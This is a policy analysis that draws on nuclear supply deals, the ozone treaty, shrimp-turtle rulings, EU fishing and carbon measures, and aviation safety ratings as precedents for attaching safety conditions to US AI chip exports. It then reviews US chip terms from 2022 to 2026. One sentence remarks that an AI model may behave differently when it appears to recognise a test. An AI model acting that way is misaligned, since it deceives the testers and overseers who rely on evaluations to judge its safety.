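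India argued that if Washington broke its promise, India would no longer have to allow inspectors at Tarapur or ask permission to reprocess the used fuel. The Reagan administration therefore agreed in 1982 that France should supply the fuel instead. France did so until the early 1990s, when it adopted the full-scope condition itself. China, which was outside the Suppliers Group, sent fuel in the mid-1990s. Russia, a member, did the same in 2001, invoking the exception for safe operation, though almost every other member objected.

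India kept its reactors running for two decades without meeting the condition, because rival suppliers undercut the condition by selling to India without it. The United States arranged the French sale itself, however, to save the inspections it already had. Inspectors stayed at Tarapur throughout, so the older condition, which covered only the goods sold, survived.

The embargo did hurt India elsewhere. India had little uranium of its own, and by 2008 its reactors were running at about half their capacity. President George W. Bush wanted India as a partner and offered to reopen nuclear trade. In return, India agreed to separate its civil and military plants, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, and sign an Additional Protocol. On 6 September 2008 the Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, waived the full-scope condition for India alone. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand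 had wanted trade to end automatically if India tested another bomb. They gave way after heavy American lobbying and a statement from India renewing its promise not to test.

The pressure achieved something, but far less than the condition required. Eight reactors stayed closed to inspectors, and imported fuel for the civil plants left more Indian uranium free for weapons. Washington's motives were partly commercial. The Bush administration had predicted reactor sales, but by September 2026 no American company had sold India a reactor, according to the Arms Control Association.

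China joined the Suppliers Group in 2004 and has since built several more power reactors in Pakistan, which, like India, refuses full-scope safeguards. China says the exception for existing contracts covers these sales because they fall under agreements that predate its membership. Many other members reject that reading for the later reactors, but they could do little because the group cannot enforce its rules and any collective decision needs China's consent. IAEA inspectors visit the Chinese-built reactors but not Pakistan's weapons plants. China has been stricter with India, blocking its entry to the group on the ground that it must first sign the NPT.

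### Two sets of terms in the Gulf

Since the 1990s the United States has often asked for more than the Suppliers Group does. American companies can sell reactors only to countries that have signed a "123 agreement", named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that governs such deals. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates signed one in which it gave up enrichment and reprocessing and accepted the Additional Protocol. American officials came to call these terms the "gold standard".

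The UAE has kept its commitments, and South Korean companies built four power reactors there that contain American technology. But its government had already renounced enrichment in a 2008 policy paper, before it signed the agreement that made this a legal obligation. The agreement also lets the UAE ask to renegotiate if another country in the region gets better terms.

Talks on a nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia had stalled for more than a decade because Riyadh refused both the Additional Protocol and a ban on enrichment. The Trump administration dropped the two demands, and the countries signed an agreement in July 2026. Under it, they will spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. If both then agree in writing, enrichment could begin at up to 5%, and the limit could rise to 20% after a further study. *Trump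 Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that, if the first study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years.

In place of the Additional Protocol, IAEA inspectors will get short-notice access to the sites where the two countries cooperate. The Arms Control Association says this arrangement gives them no right to follow up suspicions elsewhere, which was the protocol's purpose. It also notes that since 2011 the Suppliers Group has called for the protocol or a comparable regional arrangement before members sell enrichment technology. The administration considers its safeguards adequate, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, has called the inspection terms satisfactory.

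Under the agreement's commercial terms, Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers", a category that favours American firms. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promotes a partnership worth billions of dollars. On 23 July, the day after he announced the agreement, President Trump added a political condition that is not in the text, that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords and so recognise Israel.

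On 8 December 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up a resolution to block the deal, according to Al-Monitor's *Senate rejects bid to block US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The deal was due to take effect on 14 December, according to AsiaOne's *US Senate turns away effort to reject Trump's nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), although the two governments still had to exchange diplomatic notes and the administration had not dropped its demand about Israel. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January could obstruct the deal later, and *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute on the Gulf states, treats its implementation as uncertain.

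Senator Jim Risch, a Republican, had said a year earlier that any Saudi deal should meet the gold standard, but he defended this one by warning that Saudi Arabia would otherwise turn to China. That fear is reasonable for reactors, since Saudi Arabia had asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, but no American ones, to bid for its first two. The fear is weaker for enrichment, the subject of the dispute, because neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with that technology, and Russia's state company prefers to sell fuel for the life of a reactor. The United States appears to have given up its strongest condition partly for the sales and partly to prevent rival suppliers from undercutting it, which they had not done. It plans to pursue at least twenty such agreements by January 2029, and the Saudi terms are a likely model.

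### Groups that mainly list and deny

Other supplier groups coordinate refusals, and few of them offer a buyer terms that would guarantee a sale.

| Group | Dates | Goods | Main rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoCom | 1949–1994 | Arms, nuclear goods and advanced industrial technology | Embargo on the Soviet bloc and China, with exceptions by unanimous consent |
| Australia Group | Since 1985 | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | License listed goods and respect other members' refusals |
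| Missile Technology Control Regime | Since 1987 | Missiles, drones and their parts | Presume refusal for systems that can carry 500 kg for 300 km |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Since 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, including some chips and chipmaking tools | License listed goods and report certain refusals, with no veto over other members' sales |

CoCom, the Western allies' committee during the Cold War, is the closest precedent for the American chip controls on China. A Soviet factory could not gain access to a restricted machine by changing how it used it. Members loosened the rules for China in the 1980s because relations with Beijing had improved. Companies in member countries also undercut the rules. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools and computer controls that, according to American officials, helped it make quieter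 submarine propellers.

The three later groups judge a sale mainly by the buyer's likely intentions. Their members can still ask for assurances, and membership has served as a reward. Argentina scrapped its Condor II missile project under American pressure before joining the missile regime in 1993, and South Africa gave up its space rocket before joining in 1995. Both were also trying to repair relations with the West.

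The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a trade rule that is closer to the nuclear one and easier for a buyer to understand. Members may not supply the most dangerous listed chemicals to non-members. Since 2000 they have also been barred from trading with non-members in a second group, which includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas. Members may sell a third group, used widely in industry, to non-members only if they obtain a certificate of peaceful use. A country can avoid the ban by joining, which requires it to destroy any chemical weapons it has and admit inspectors. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a similar rule on trade with non-members.

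The trade rule helped persuade the United States, among others, to ratify. American chemical companies, which stood to lose sales abroad, lobbied the Senate, and it approved ratification in April 1997, five days before the convention took effect. The Clinton administration and many generals also wanted ratification, so the trade rule was only part of the reason. The convention now has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed without ratifying, which suggests that lost trade in chemicals matters less to a government that sees its security at stake.

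## Trade conditions for environmental protection and air safety

Governments have also used trade to enforce rules on pollution, fishing and flying. In most of these cases, the state that sets the condition is a customer that refuses to buy another country's shrimp or steel, or to let its airlines land, until that country meets a standard. The ozone treaty is an exception, because its members refused both to buy and to sell.

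### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The main ones were CFCs, which cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosols and cleaned circuit boards. They do the same damage wherever they escape, so a factory that moved to a non-member country would have cancelled out the cuts made by treaty members.

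The negotiators therefore included a rule on trade with non-members. Under the current text, the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, members have had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members since January 1990 and exports to them since January 1993. They must also discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals. A non-member is exempt if it submits its figures and satisfies a meeting of the members that it is keeping to the treaty's limits. So trade depended on a country's conduct, which it usually proved by joining the treaty.

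The rule also covers goods that contain the chemicals. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the protocol's members drew up a list of such goods, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosols. The list took effect in May 1992, and members had a year to stop importing these goods from non-members. They also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. They dropped the idea after experts reported in 1993 that the solvents left no detectable trace in electronics.

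Every state now belongs to the Montreal Protocol. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* counts 151 that have joined since the treaty took effect in 1989. No state has ever withdrawn, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade (Dugoua 2021).

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade rule changed a government's decision. The share of its ozone-depleting chemicals that it made itself rose from 36% in 1989 to 52% in 1990. The OECD study judged that it could probably have become self-sufficient, so a ban on selling it the chemicals was quickly becoming less effective. Early estimates also put the cost of converting its factories far above the aid it could expect. But South Korea had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access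 to the American and European markets. It joined in 1992. A year later, members abandoned the ban on goods made with CFCs as impractical. That ban would have hit electronics hardest, and the threat of it was part of why South Korea joined.

India and China would not join the Montreal Protocol without financial help. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, when members agreed in London to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. The fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and members set aside another $80 million for when India and China joined. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply, so they did not have to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals immediately. China's consumption of the main ones nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994.

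OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the fund from that of the trade rule. The fund brought in the two largest developing countries, and each new member then shrank the market still open to countries that had not joined. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the trade rule more credit. He argues that the threat to ban trade was credible because the bans would have kept production from moving abroad, which members wanted anyway. He also argues that members never had to carry out the threat, though this is truer of the bans on goods than of the ban on importing the chemicals, which was already in force in 1990, when most developing countries had not joined. Barrett grants that ozone was an unusually easy problem. Substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell them.

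Other members' decisions could also have delayed a country's ratification. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) estimates how ratifications of the Montreal Protocol influenced one another by modelling it as a game in which every government decides in each period whether to join. Another country's entry can lead a government to join sooner, as the shrinking market did, or let it wait and benefit from others' protection of the ozone layer. The study of 151 accessions finds that, among 647 environmental treaties, those with more trade restrictions later gain more members and amendments. This is a correlation across very different treaties, and Beron and colleagues (2003), cited in the study, dispute that the trade rule made the Montreal Protocol more attractive to join.

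### Shrimp, turtles and what the WTO allows

No country has challenged the ozone rule at the World Trade Organization (WTO), probably because almost every WTO member belongs to the treaty. A condition that one country sets alone is easier to challenge. The leading case on such conditions concerns shrimp.

Shrimp nets drown sea turtles, so by the late 1980s the United States required its own boats to fit a turtle excluder device, a metal grid that steers turtles out of the net through a flap. In 1989 Congress passed Section 609, which bars shrimp imports from countries whose boats endanger turtles. To keep exporting shrimp to the United States, a country needed an annual certificate from the State Department, which it could usually get by requiring a similar device. The department first applied the law to 14 countries around the Caribbean and gave them three years to adapt. In December 1995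 an American court ordered that it apply worldwide from the following May, which gave Asian exporters about four months.

India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In May 1998 a panel ruled for them on the broad ground that import conditions of this type threatened the trading system. That October the Appellate Body, then the WTO's highest court, rejected the panel's reasoning. GATT, the main trade agreement, allows restrictions that help conserve exhaustible natural resources, and the judges held that turtles qualified even though the shrimp were caught far from American waters.

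The United States still lost because of how it had applied the law. It had required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, whatever their local conditions. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to negotiate one with the four complainants, and it had given the complainants less time and technical help than it gave the countries in the Americas. It had even turned away shrimp from boats that used the device if their country had no certificate.

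Washington kept the law and rewrote its guidelines in 1999. A country could now qualify with a different programme that protected turtles equally well, and uncertified countries could sell individual shipments from boats that used the device. American diplomats also opened talks on turtles with Indian Ocean countries. Malaysia complained again, and in October 2001 the Appellate Body ruled for the United States. It held that Washington had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement before enforcing its law. A state can therefore make access to its market depend on how foreigners produce something, if it treats countries in similar situations alike, accepts other methods that work as well, and gives them a fair chance to comply.

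The condition changed fishing practice. Thailand made the device compulsory in 1996, while it was complaining about the law, and about a dozen countries have maintained similar rules largely to keep their certificates. American inspectors examine nets in foreign ports. Mexico lost its certificate in April 2021 after poor inspection results and regained it that October. India has had less reason to comply. The United States banned its wild-caught shrimp in the late 2010s, but the law does not apply to farmed shrimp, and India became the largest foreign supplier of shrimp to the United States by farming them. India's loss from a ban (L in the bargaining model) was therefore small.

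### Yellow and red cards for fishing

The European Union (EU) applies a similar condition to whole fishing fleets. Since 2010 it has required imported fish to have a certificate, signed by the government whose flag the boat flies, stating that the fish were caught legally. If that government does not police its boats, the European Commission can give it a yellow card, a formal warning with a list of things to fix. If the government fails to improve, it gets a red card, and EU members stop importing fish from its boats. By mid-2024 the Commission had warned 28 countries and given eight of them red cards.

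Sri Lanka got a yellow card from the European Commission in November 2012 because its boats were fishing illegally on the high seas and it had no adequate penalties for them. The Commission moved to a red card in October 2014, and in January 2015 a ban took effect on Sri Lanka's fish exports to the EU, which had been worth about €74 million a year and were mostly swordfish and tuna. A new government, elected that month, raised the fines, fitted satellite trackers to some 1,500 boats and introduced logbooks. The EU lifted the ban in June 2016. Sri Lanka had done little during two years of warnings but made the reforms within about eighteen months of losing the market, so the ban very probably caused them, though the change of government helped.

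Thailand gave way to the warning alone. Its military government rewrote the fisheries law within months of getting a yellow card in April 2015, and the Commission withdrew the card in January 2019. Thai fishing companies have since pressed parliament to loosen the law, which suggests that compliance depended partly on the threat. Vietnam got a yellow card in 2017 and was still trying to have it withdrawn eight years later.

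An older scheme also suggests that such reforms can be fragile. An international commission on Atlantic tuna restricts imports of tuna from the ships of non-member countries. According to the study of 647 treaties, Belize, Honduras, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Sierra Leone reformed their fisheries and joined under this pressure. All but Honduras later received a card from the EU. The EU may also avoid targeting countries that can retaliate. China has the world's largest distant-water fleet and a long record of complaints against its boats, yet by 2025 the European Commission had never given it a card. Unlike Sri Lanka, China could retaliate in ways that Europe would notice.

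### Europe's carbon charge

No climate treaty has had a provision like Article 4. Barrett points out that a country that missed its target under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol only had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, and its target for that period would need its consent. Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30% above its target, and it faced no penalty. The EU's carbon border charge is the first large attempt to attach a trade cost to another country's climate policy.

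Since 2005 European power stations and heavy industry have needed a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU's carbon border charge makes importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity pay the same price for the emissions from producing those goods. European factories still receive some permits free, so the charge begins low and rises as the EU phases out the free permits by 2034.

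Suppose that making a tonne of imported steel released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, that the EU benchmark for efficient steelmaking is 1.4 tonnes, and that a permit costs €75. In 2026 European plants get 97.5% of the benchmark free, so the importer owes for

2 − (0.975 × 1.4) = 0.635 tonnes

which comes to about €48. In 2034 it will owe for all 2 tonnes, or €150. The importer can deduct any carbon price that the producer has already paid at home. A government that taxes its own steelmakers therefore keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe, and its exporters are no worse off. Few trade conditions make compliance so cheap for the exporting country.

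The charge has applied to goods entering the EU since January 2026, but importers will not buy their first certificates until February 2027. Any response by other governments so far has therefore been to the announced threat of having to pay.

| Country | Step towards a carbon price | Likely influence of the EU charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turkey | Law of July 2025 creating a permit market | Strong: about 40% of its goods exports go to the EU |
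| China | Added steel, cement and aluminium to its permit market in 2025 | Some: it had planned this for years, but the sectors and timing match |
| India | Permit market approved in 2023, with trading planned for 2026 | Some, although the government attacks the charge as protectionism |
| Brazil | Law of December 2024 creating a permit market | Weak: domestic climate policy and forest interests mattered more |
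| Japan | Compulsory permit trading from April 2026 | Weak: it exports little of the covered goods to the EU |

The charge looks decisive only in Turkey, which is also a candidate for EU membership and would have to adopt European climate law eventually. China's government gives out most permits free, so steelmakers there pay little, and importers can deduct only what the steelmakers actually pay. A country can thus comply on paper while changing little, just as Norland could pass a testing law and never enforce it.

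The charge also shows how hard it is to set a condition on something that leaves no trace in the product. Barrett warned in 2008 that making two identical goods in the same country could produce very different emissions, depending for instance on where the factory got its electricity. The EU asks for verified data from each plant and otherwise applies default values, set high enough to encourage producers to report. But a steel company with one clean plant and several dirty ones can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere without changing its total emissions.

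The United States, which has no federal carbon price, has pressed the EU to relax its carbon border charge, and in their joint trade statement of August 2025 the EU promised to work on extra flexibility. Russia opened a WTO case against the charge in May 2025. The EU designed the charge with the turtle rulings in mind, so it credits foreign carbon prices and applies the same price at home, but a final ruling may never come. The Appellate Body has not had enough judges to hear appeals since December 2019, because Washington blocked new appointments, so a losing government can stall a case by appealing.

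Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, use theory and an experiment to study countries' decisions to tie trade cooperation to a shared good such as a stable climate. They find that if each country decides alone whether to make the link, the result is at best a coordination game, in which all would gain if all made the link but no country can be sure that the others will. Europe is currently the only large market with a carbon charge at its border, although Britain plans to introduce one in January 2027.

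### Ratings for aviation regulators

Air safety is the clearest precedent for making access depend on a safety standard. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and crashed, killing 73 people. Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing the regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States. Its assessors visit each regulator and check it against the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport. They look at whether the country has adequate aviation laws, enough trained inspectors, and proper procedures for licensing pilots and approving aircraft, and whether it routinely follows up on the faults it finds.

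A regulator that meets the standards gets a Category 1 rating. If it gets Category 2, the airlines it oversees can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and U.S. airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

The FAA downgraded Mexico's air safety rating on 25 May 2021, less than a month after Mexico lost its shrimp certificate. Mexican airlines could not open new routes to the United States, their most important foreign market, just as travel was recovering from the pandemic, while American airlines could still add routes to Mexico. Mexico amended its aviation law, hired and trained inspectors, and took advice from FAA experts. It regained Category 1 on 14 September 2023. The Mexican government had said throughout that it wanted the rating back, partly to attract American flights to a new airport outside Mexico City, and its reforms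 closely followed the FAA's findings. The four questions have unusually clear answers in this case: the United States controlled access to the market, it demanded safety oversight, the demand was a published condition of access, and Mexico complied because of it.

The EU goes further and bans airlines outright, under a rule it adopted in 2005 after an Egyptian charter plane crashed into the Red Sea in January 2004 and killed 148 people, most of them French tourists. Before the crash, national regulators had different information about the airline. Now one list applies across the EU, and the Commission can ban a single airline or every airline that a weak regulator supervises. In June 2025 the list had 169 airlines, 142 of them from 17 countries with inadequate regulators.

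Indonesia's experience suggests that bans can work in stages. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in July 2007 after a series of crashes. In July 2009 it cleared Garuda, the national carrier, and three others that had shown they met the standards, and it cleared the last in June 2018. An airline that improved early did not have to wait for its regulator to deal with every competitor. Many airlines on the EU's list of banned carriers have never flown to Europe and lose little from a ban except reputation, which may be why some countries have stayed on the list for well over a decade.

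Both schemes rely on minimum standards set by the UN agency and accepted by nearly every state. The 1944 convention that created the agency obliges countries to recognise each other's certificates only where those standards are met. Russia's downgrade in 2022 was more closely tied to politics. After invading Ukraine, Russia re-registered hundreds of leased foreign aircraft without valid safety certificates, and the EU put Russian airlines on its list for that reason. But the United States and the EU had already stopped selling Russia aircraft and spare parts, and Russian airlines responded by stripping some planes to repair others. Denying Russia these inputs for political reasons probably made flying there more dangerous.

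### Withholding a market and withholding an input

The aircraft parts resemble AI chips more closely than the landing rights do. A state that controls chips is a seller threatening a buyer, whereas the United States in the shrimp case and the EU in the fishing case were buyers threatening sellers. This difference changes the supplier's side of the bargain, mostly in ways that make AI conditions less promising.

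Refusing to buy tends to help the refusing state's own producers. American shrimpers, who already paid for turtle devices, gained when foreign boats without them lost access to the American market. European steelmakers want the carbon charge, and US airlines could add routes between the US and Mexico when Mexican airlines could not. A threat is easy to believe when carrying it out benefits people at home, so p, the chance that the state carries it out, is high. Refusing to sell costs the state's own companies money, as in the Norland example, and a company such as Nvidia would complain to Congress about the lost sale.

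Refusing to buy a country's exports can also stay effective longer than refusing to sell it inputs. A country that loses a market needs other rich customers, and the United States and Europe remained the richest customers for swordfish and electronics for decades. If it loses an input instead, it can start making its own. South Korea raised the share of its ozone-depleting chemicals that it made at home by 16 percentage points in a single year, long before it had replaced its American and European customers. Chips are far harder to make than CFCs, but a country denied them can also move toward making its own.

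Conditions on inputs do have one advantage over conditions on imports, which cover only the goods sold to the country that sets them. A fishing fleet can use turtle excluder devices only when it fishes for American buyers, and a steel company can send Europe its cleanest steel. A condition on chips could cover every model that a buyer trains on them, including models it never sells abroad.

Any such condition would need a standard that outsiders can check. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper about governing attempts to cool the planet with reflective particles, attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its choice of what to measure. Governments report tonnes of chemicals produced and consumed, officials compare the reports with trade statistics, and independent scientists measure the chemicals in the air. An inspector can also see whether a net has a turtle grid in it.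 But testers do not yet agree on how to measure whether an AI model is safe, and a model may behave differently when it appears to recognise a test. The aviation schemes avoid part of this difficulty because the FAA checks whether a country's regulator has the laws, staff and procedures to identify unsafe aircraft, rather than trying to predict which aircraft will crash. A chip exporter could assess a country's AI regulator in the same way, as some proposals for certifying AI jurisdictions suggest.

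The states that set these conditions had already met them. American boats used turtle devices before Section 609 existed, and European industry had needed carbon permits for more than two decades before importers faced the charge. Their governments therefore knew what compliance cost, and foreign governments could not easily call the demand a pretext. A government that required AI safety tests of foreign buyers but not of its own laboratories would have neither advantage. It would also struggle to defend the condition under the turtle rulings, because GATT's conservation and health exceptions forbid arbitrary discrimination between countries.

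A chip exporter that wanted to add a safety condition might not need those exceptions. GATT restricts export bans as well as import bans, but it has a separate exception for a member's essential security interests, with no similar ban on discrimination. The United States justifies its chip controls as security measures. An exporter would therefore have a legal reason to call its safety condition a security condition, and little legal pressure to apply it evenly.

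## What the United States has demanded in return for AI chips

Washington has attached many terms to AI chips since 2022. Most concern security, and a growing share are commercial. None of the published terms required buyers to test the AI they built on the chips, add safeguards to it or report incidents, though a few came close enough to show that Washington could have included such requirements.

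Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, distinguishes three strategies for a country that leads in AI. It can keep the best technology for itself and a few friends (control), sell widely so that other countries come to rely on its products (diffusion), or trade access for concessions (leverage). Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which Winter-Levy co-wrote, calls diffusion "promotion" and points out that the three strategies conflict. Safety conditions fit most naturally under leverage, but a government could also use leverage to demand anything else it wants.

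| Date | Measure | Main terms | Kind | Legal form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Controls on China | None that a buyer could meet | Denial | Published rule |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Secure data centres, country quotas, protected model weights | Security | Published rule, never enforced |
| May to November 2025 | Gulf deals | Investment in the US, guarding and reporting on chips | Commercial and security | Government agreements and individual licences |
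| August 2025 | H20 sales to China | 15% of revenue | Commercial | No published rule |
| January 2026 | H200 sales to China | Customer checks, no military use, 25% charge | Security and commercial | Published rule and a tariff |
| Early 2026 | Draft worldwide rule | Security promises and investment for the largest orders | Security and commercial | Draft, withdrawn |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese firms | Security | Published rule, in force |

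### How a ban on China gave Washington leverage elsewhere

The October 2022 ban affected Nvidia and its American rival AMD (CSIS, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, 2022). Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips and so fell just outside the limits. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the limits to cover them, and Nvidia then designed the weaker H20.

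In 2023, BIS also began requiring licences for chips going to the Middle East and Central Asia, because it feared that buyers there would pass them to China. The Gulf states wanted very large numbers of chips and now needed American permission for each purchase, so a policy meant to keep chips from China also gave Washington bargaining power over the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

The first concession came from G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Its chief executive said in December 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not keep working with both the United States and China, and its investment fund later sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, with the support of the American and Emirati governments. This is good evidence that leverage works, because the chief executive publicly named access to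 American technology as the reason for complying. The demand was also narrow and easy to check, and the buyer was friendly.

The Microsoft deal also came with a binding agreement in which the two companies promised both governments that they would develop and use AI in a secure, trusted and responsible way. This came closer to a safety condition than any other arrangement around chips for foreign buyers. But it was an agreement between companies, and the public descriptions of it are general and include no test that a model must pass.

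In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a programme to approve foreign data centres in advance, so that they could receive chips without a licence for each shipment. In its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), BIS promised a rigorous review against detailed and verifiable criteria. Applicants might have to describe their customers and security measures, and the host government had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). This assurance covered protecting the chips and other goods from theft and misuse, but not the behaviour of AI models.

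### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published its most ambitious attempt to attach conditions to AI chip exports on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered chip exports to every country and, for the first time, the weights of some AI models.

It divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies faced almost no limits. China, Russia and about 20 other countries under American arms embargoes (listed by the law firm Perkins Coie) remained under the existing ban. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states, was in the middle tier. A company there could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Beyond that, each country had a quota of about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027. A country could double its quota by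 signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, technology security and clean energy.

A data-centre company could go beyond the quota if BIS approved it as a "validated end user". The rule had two versions of this status, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single approval to build almost anywhere. Companies from other countries not under an arms embargo could get approval for particular locations. Both had to meet standards for physical, computer and personnel security, and report to BIS. An approved cloud company could place at most 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and 25% in the tier as a whole. American companies also had to keep most of their AI computing power in the United States.

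The controls on weights applied to unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold few if any companies had reached at the time. Developers could not store these weights in embargoed countries. They could send them abroad only to companies that were from the allied group and met strict cybersecurity standards.

Officials wanted these limits partly because they feared a capable model could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They addressed the danger by restricting who could hold a model's weights, so an approved company could still sell the public access to an untested model.

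BIS did seek safety information from developers in the United States, proposing in September 2024 that they report their largest training runs and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. BIS never finished this rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on his first day back in office. If both rules had survived, a later administration could have asked foreign buyers for the same reports without demanding more of them than of American companies.

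On 13 May 2025, two days before the Diffusion Rule was due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and insulted dozens of countries by ranking them in a second tier. The Carnegie Endowment had advised the administration to keep the tiers but admit more allies, and to show middle-tier countries how they could move up. Because BIS never applied the rule, we can't know whether India or Poland would have accepted its security standards to get more chips.

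Dropping the Diffusion Rule also caused confusion about Chinese companies abroad. Since 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had required licences for chips going to any company based in China, wherever its data centre was. After May 2025, Chinese firms with subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have bought advanced Nvidia chips without licences, according to Reuters reporting summarised by Quartz (2026). A year later, BIS (2026) said in guidance that its promise not to enforce the rule had never covered such sales.

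### Chips for the Gulf

President Trump visited the Gulf the week BIS dropped the rule. In Abu Dhabi, he and the Emirati president announced a data-centre campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, enough for about 3.5 million H100s on the figures given earlier. In return, the UAE agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to stop chips from being diverted. Saudi Arabia had announced $600 billion of investment in the United States, and its new state-owned AI company, Humain, ordered Nvidia chips.

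The chips did not follow immediately. Press reports in October 2025 linked the first large licences for the UAE to progress on its promised investments. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if they met strict security and reporting requirements. The GB300 is a newer Nvidia chip with roughly two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so each company could buy the equivalent of almost 90,000 H100s. Under the Diffusion Rule, the basic quota for the entire UAE had been 50,000, or 100,000 with a government agreement.

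The UAE probably would have invested a good deal in American technology anyway, because its state funds were already doing so and it had announced a $1.4 trillion plan two months before the visit. The licences may have sped up particular projects. The security terms are harder to judge because US law keeps individual licences confidential, so some could contain undisclosed terms. Officials have publicly mentioned investment, security and reporting on the chips, but not testing of the models that G42 and Humain train.

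### A price for selling to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars in inventory and commitments. The administration reversed course in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal in which China resumed shipments of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down.

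The payment was a commercial condition on the seller and required nothing of the Chinese buyer. Its legal basis was also weak, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment. Nvidia had hoped to sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter, which would have brought the government $300 million to $750 million. But Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the chip on security grounds, and sales came to about $50 million.

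Trump announced a larger version on 8 December 2025, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) recounts. Nvidia could sell the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20, if the government received 25%. This time BIS published the conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exporters that could certify a long list of points:

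- China's purchases of a chip model would not exceed half of what American customers had bought, measured in computing power.
- The sale would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers.
- The chips would not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, directly or through rented access.
- The buyer would screen its customers, guard the building and name its remote users in China and seven other countries.
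- A cloud company using the chips would not pass on model weights trained on them to users it had not disclosed, unless BIS agreed.
- An independent American laboratory would test a sample from each shipment.

The first two terms protect American customers and the American lead in computing power, so they are partly commercial. The next three are security conditions. The laboratory test is the only independent testing that the United States has required in return for AI chips. The laboratory confirms that the chips are no faster than the exporter claimed, but no term requires anyone to test the AI.

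The term on model weights is a useful precedent because BIS used it to claim authority over a model that a Chinese company would train after the chips left the United States. If BIS can require the buyer not to give the weights to certain people, it can presumably also require the buyer to have outsiders test the model first. The absence of safety terms therefore looks more like a choice by officials than a limit of the licensing system.

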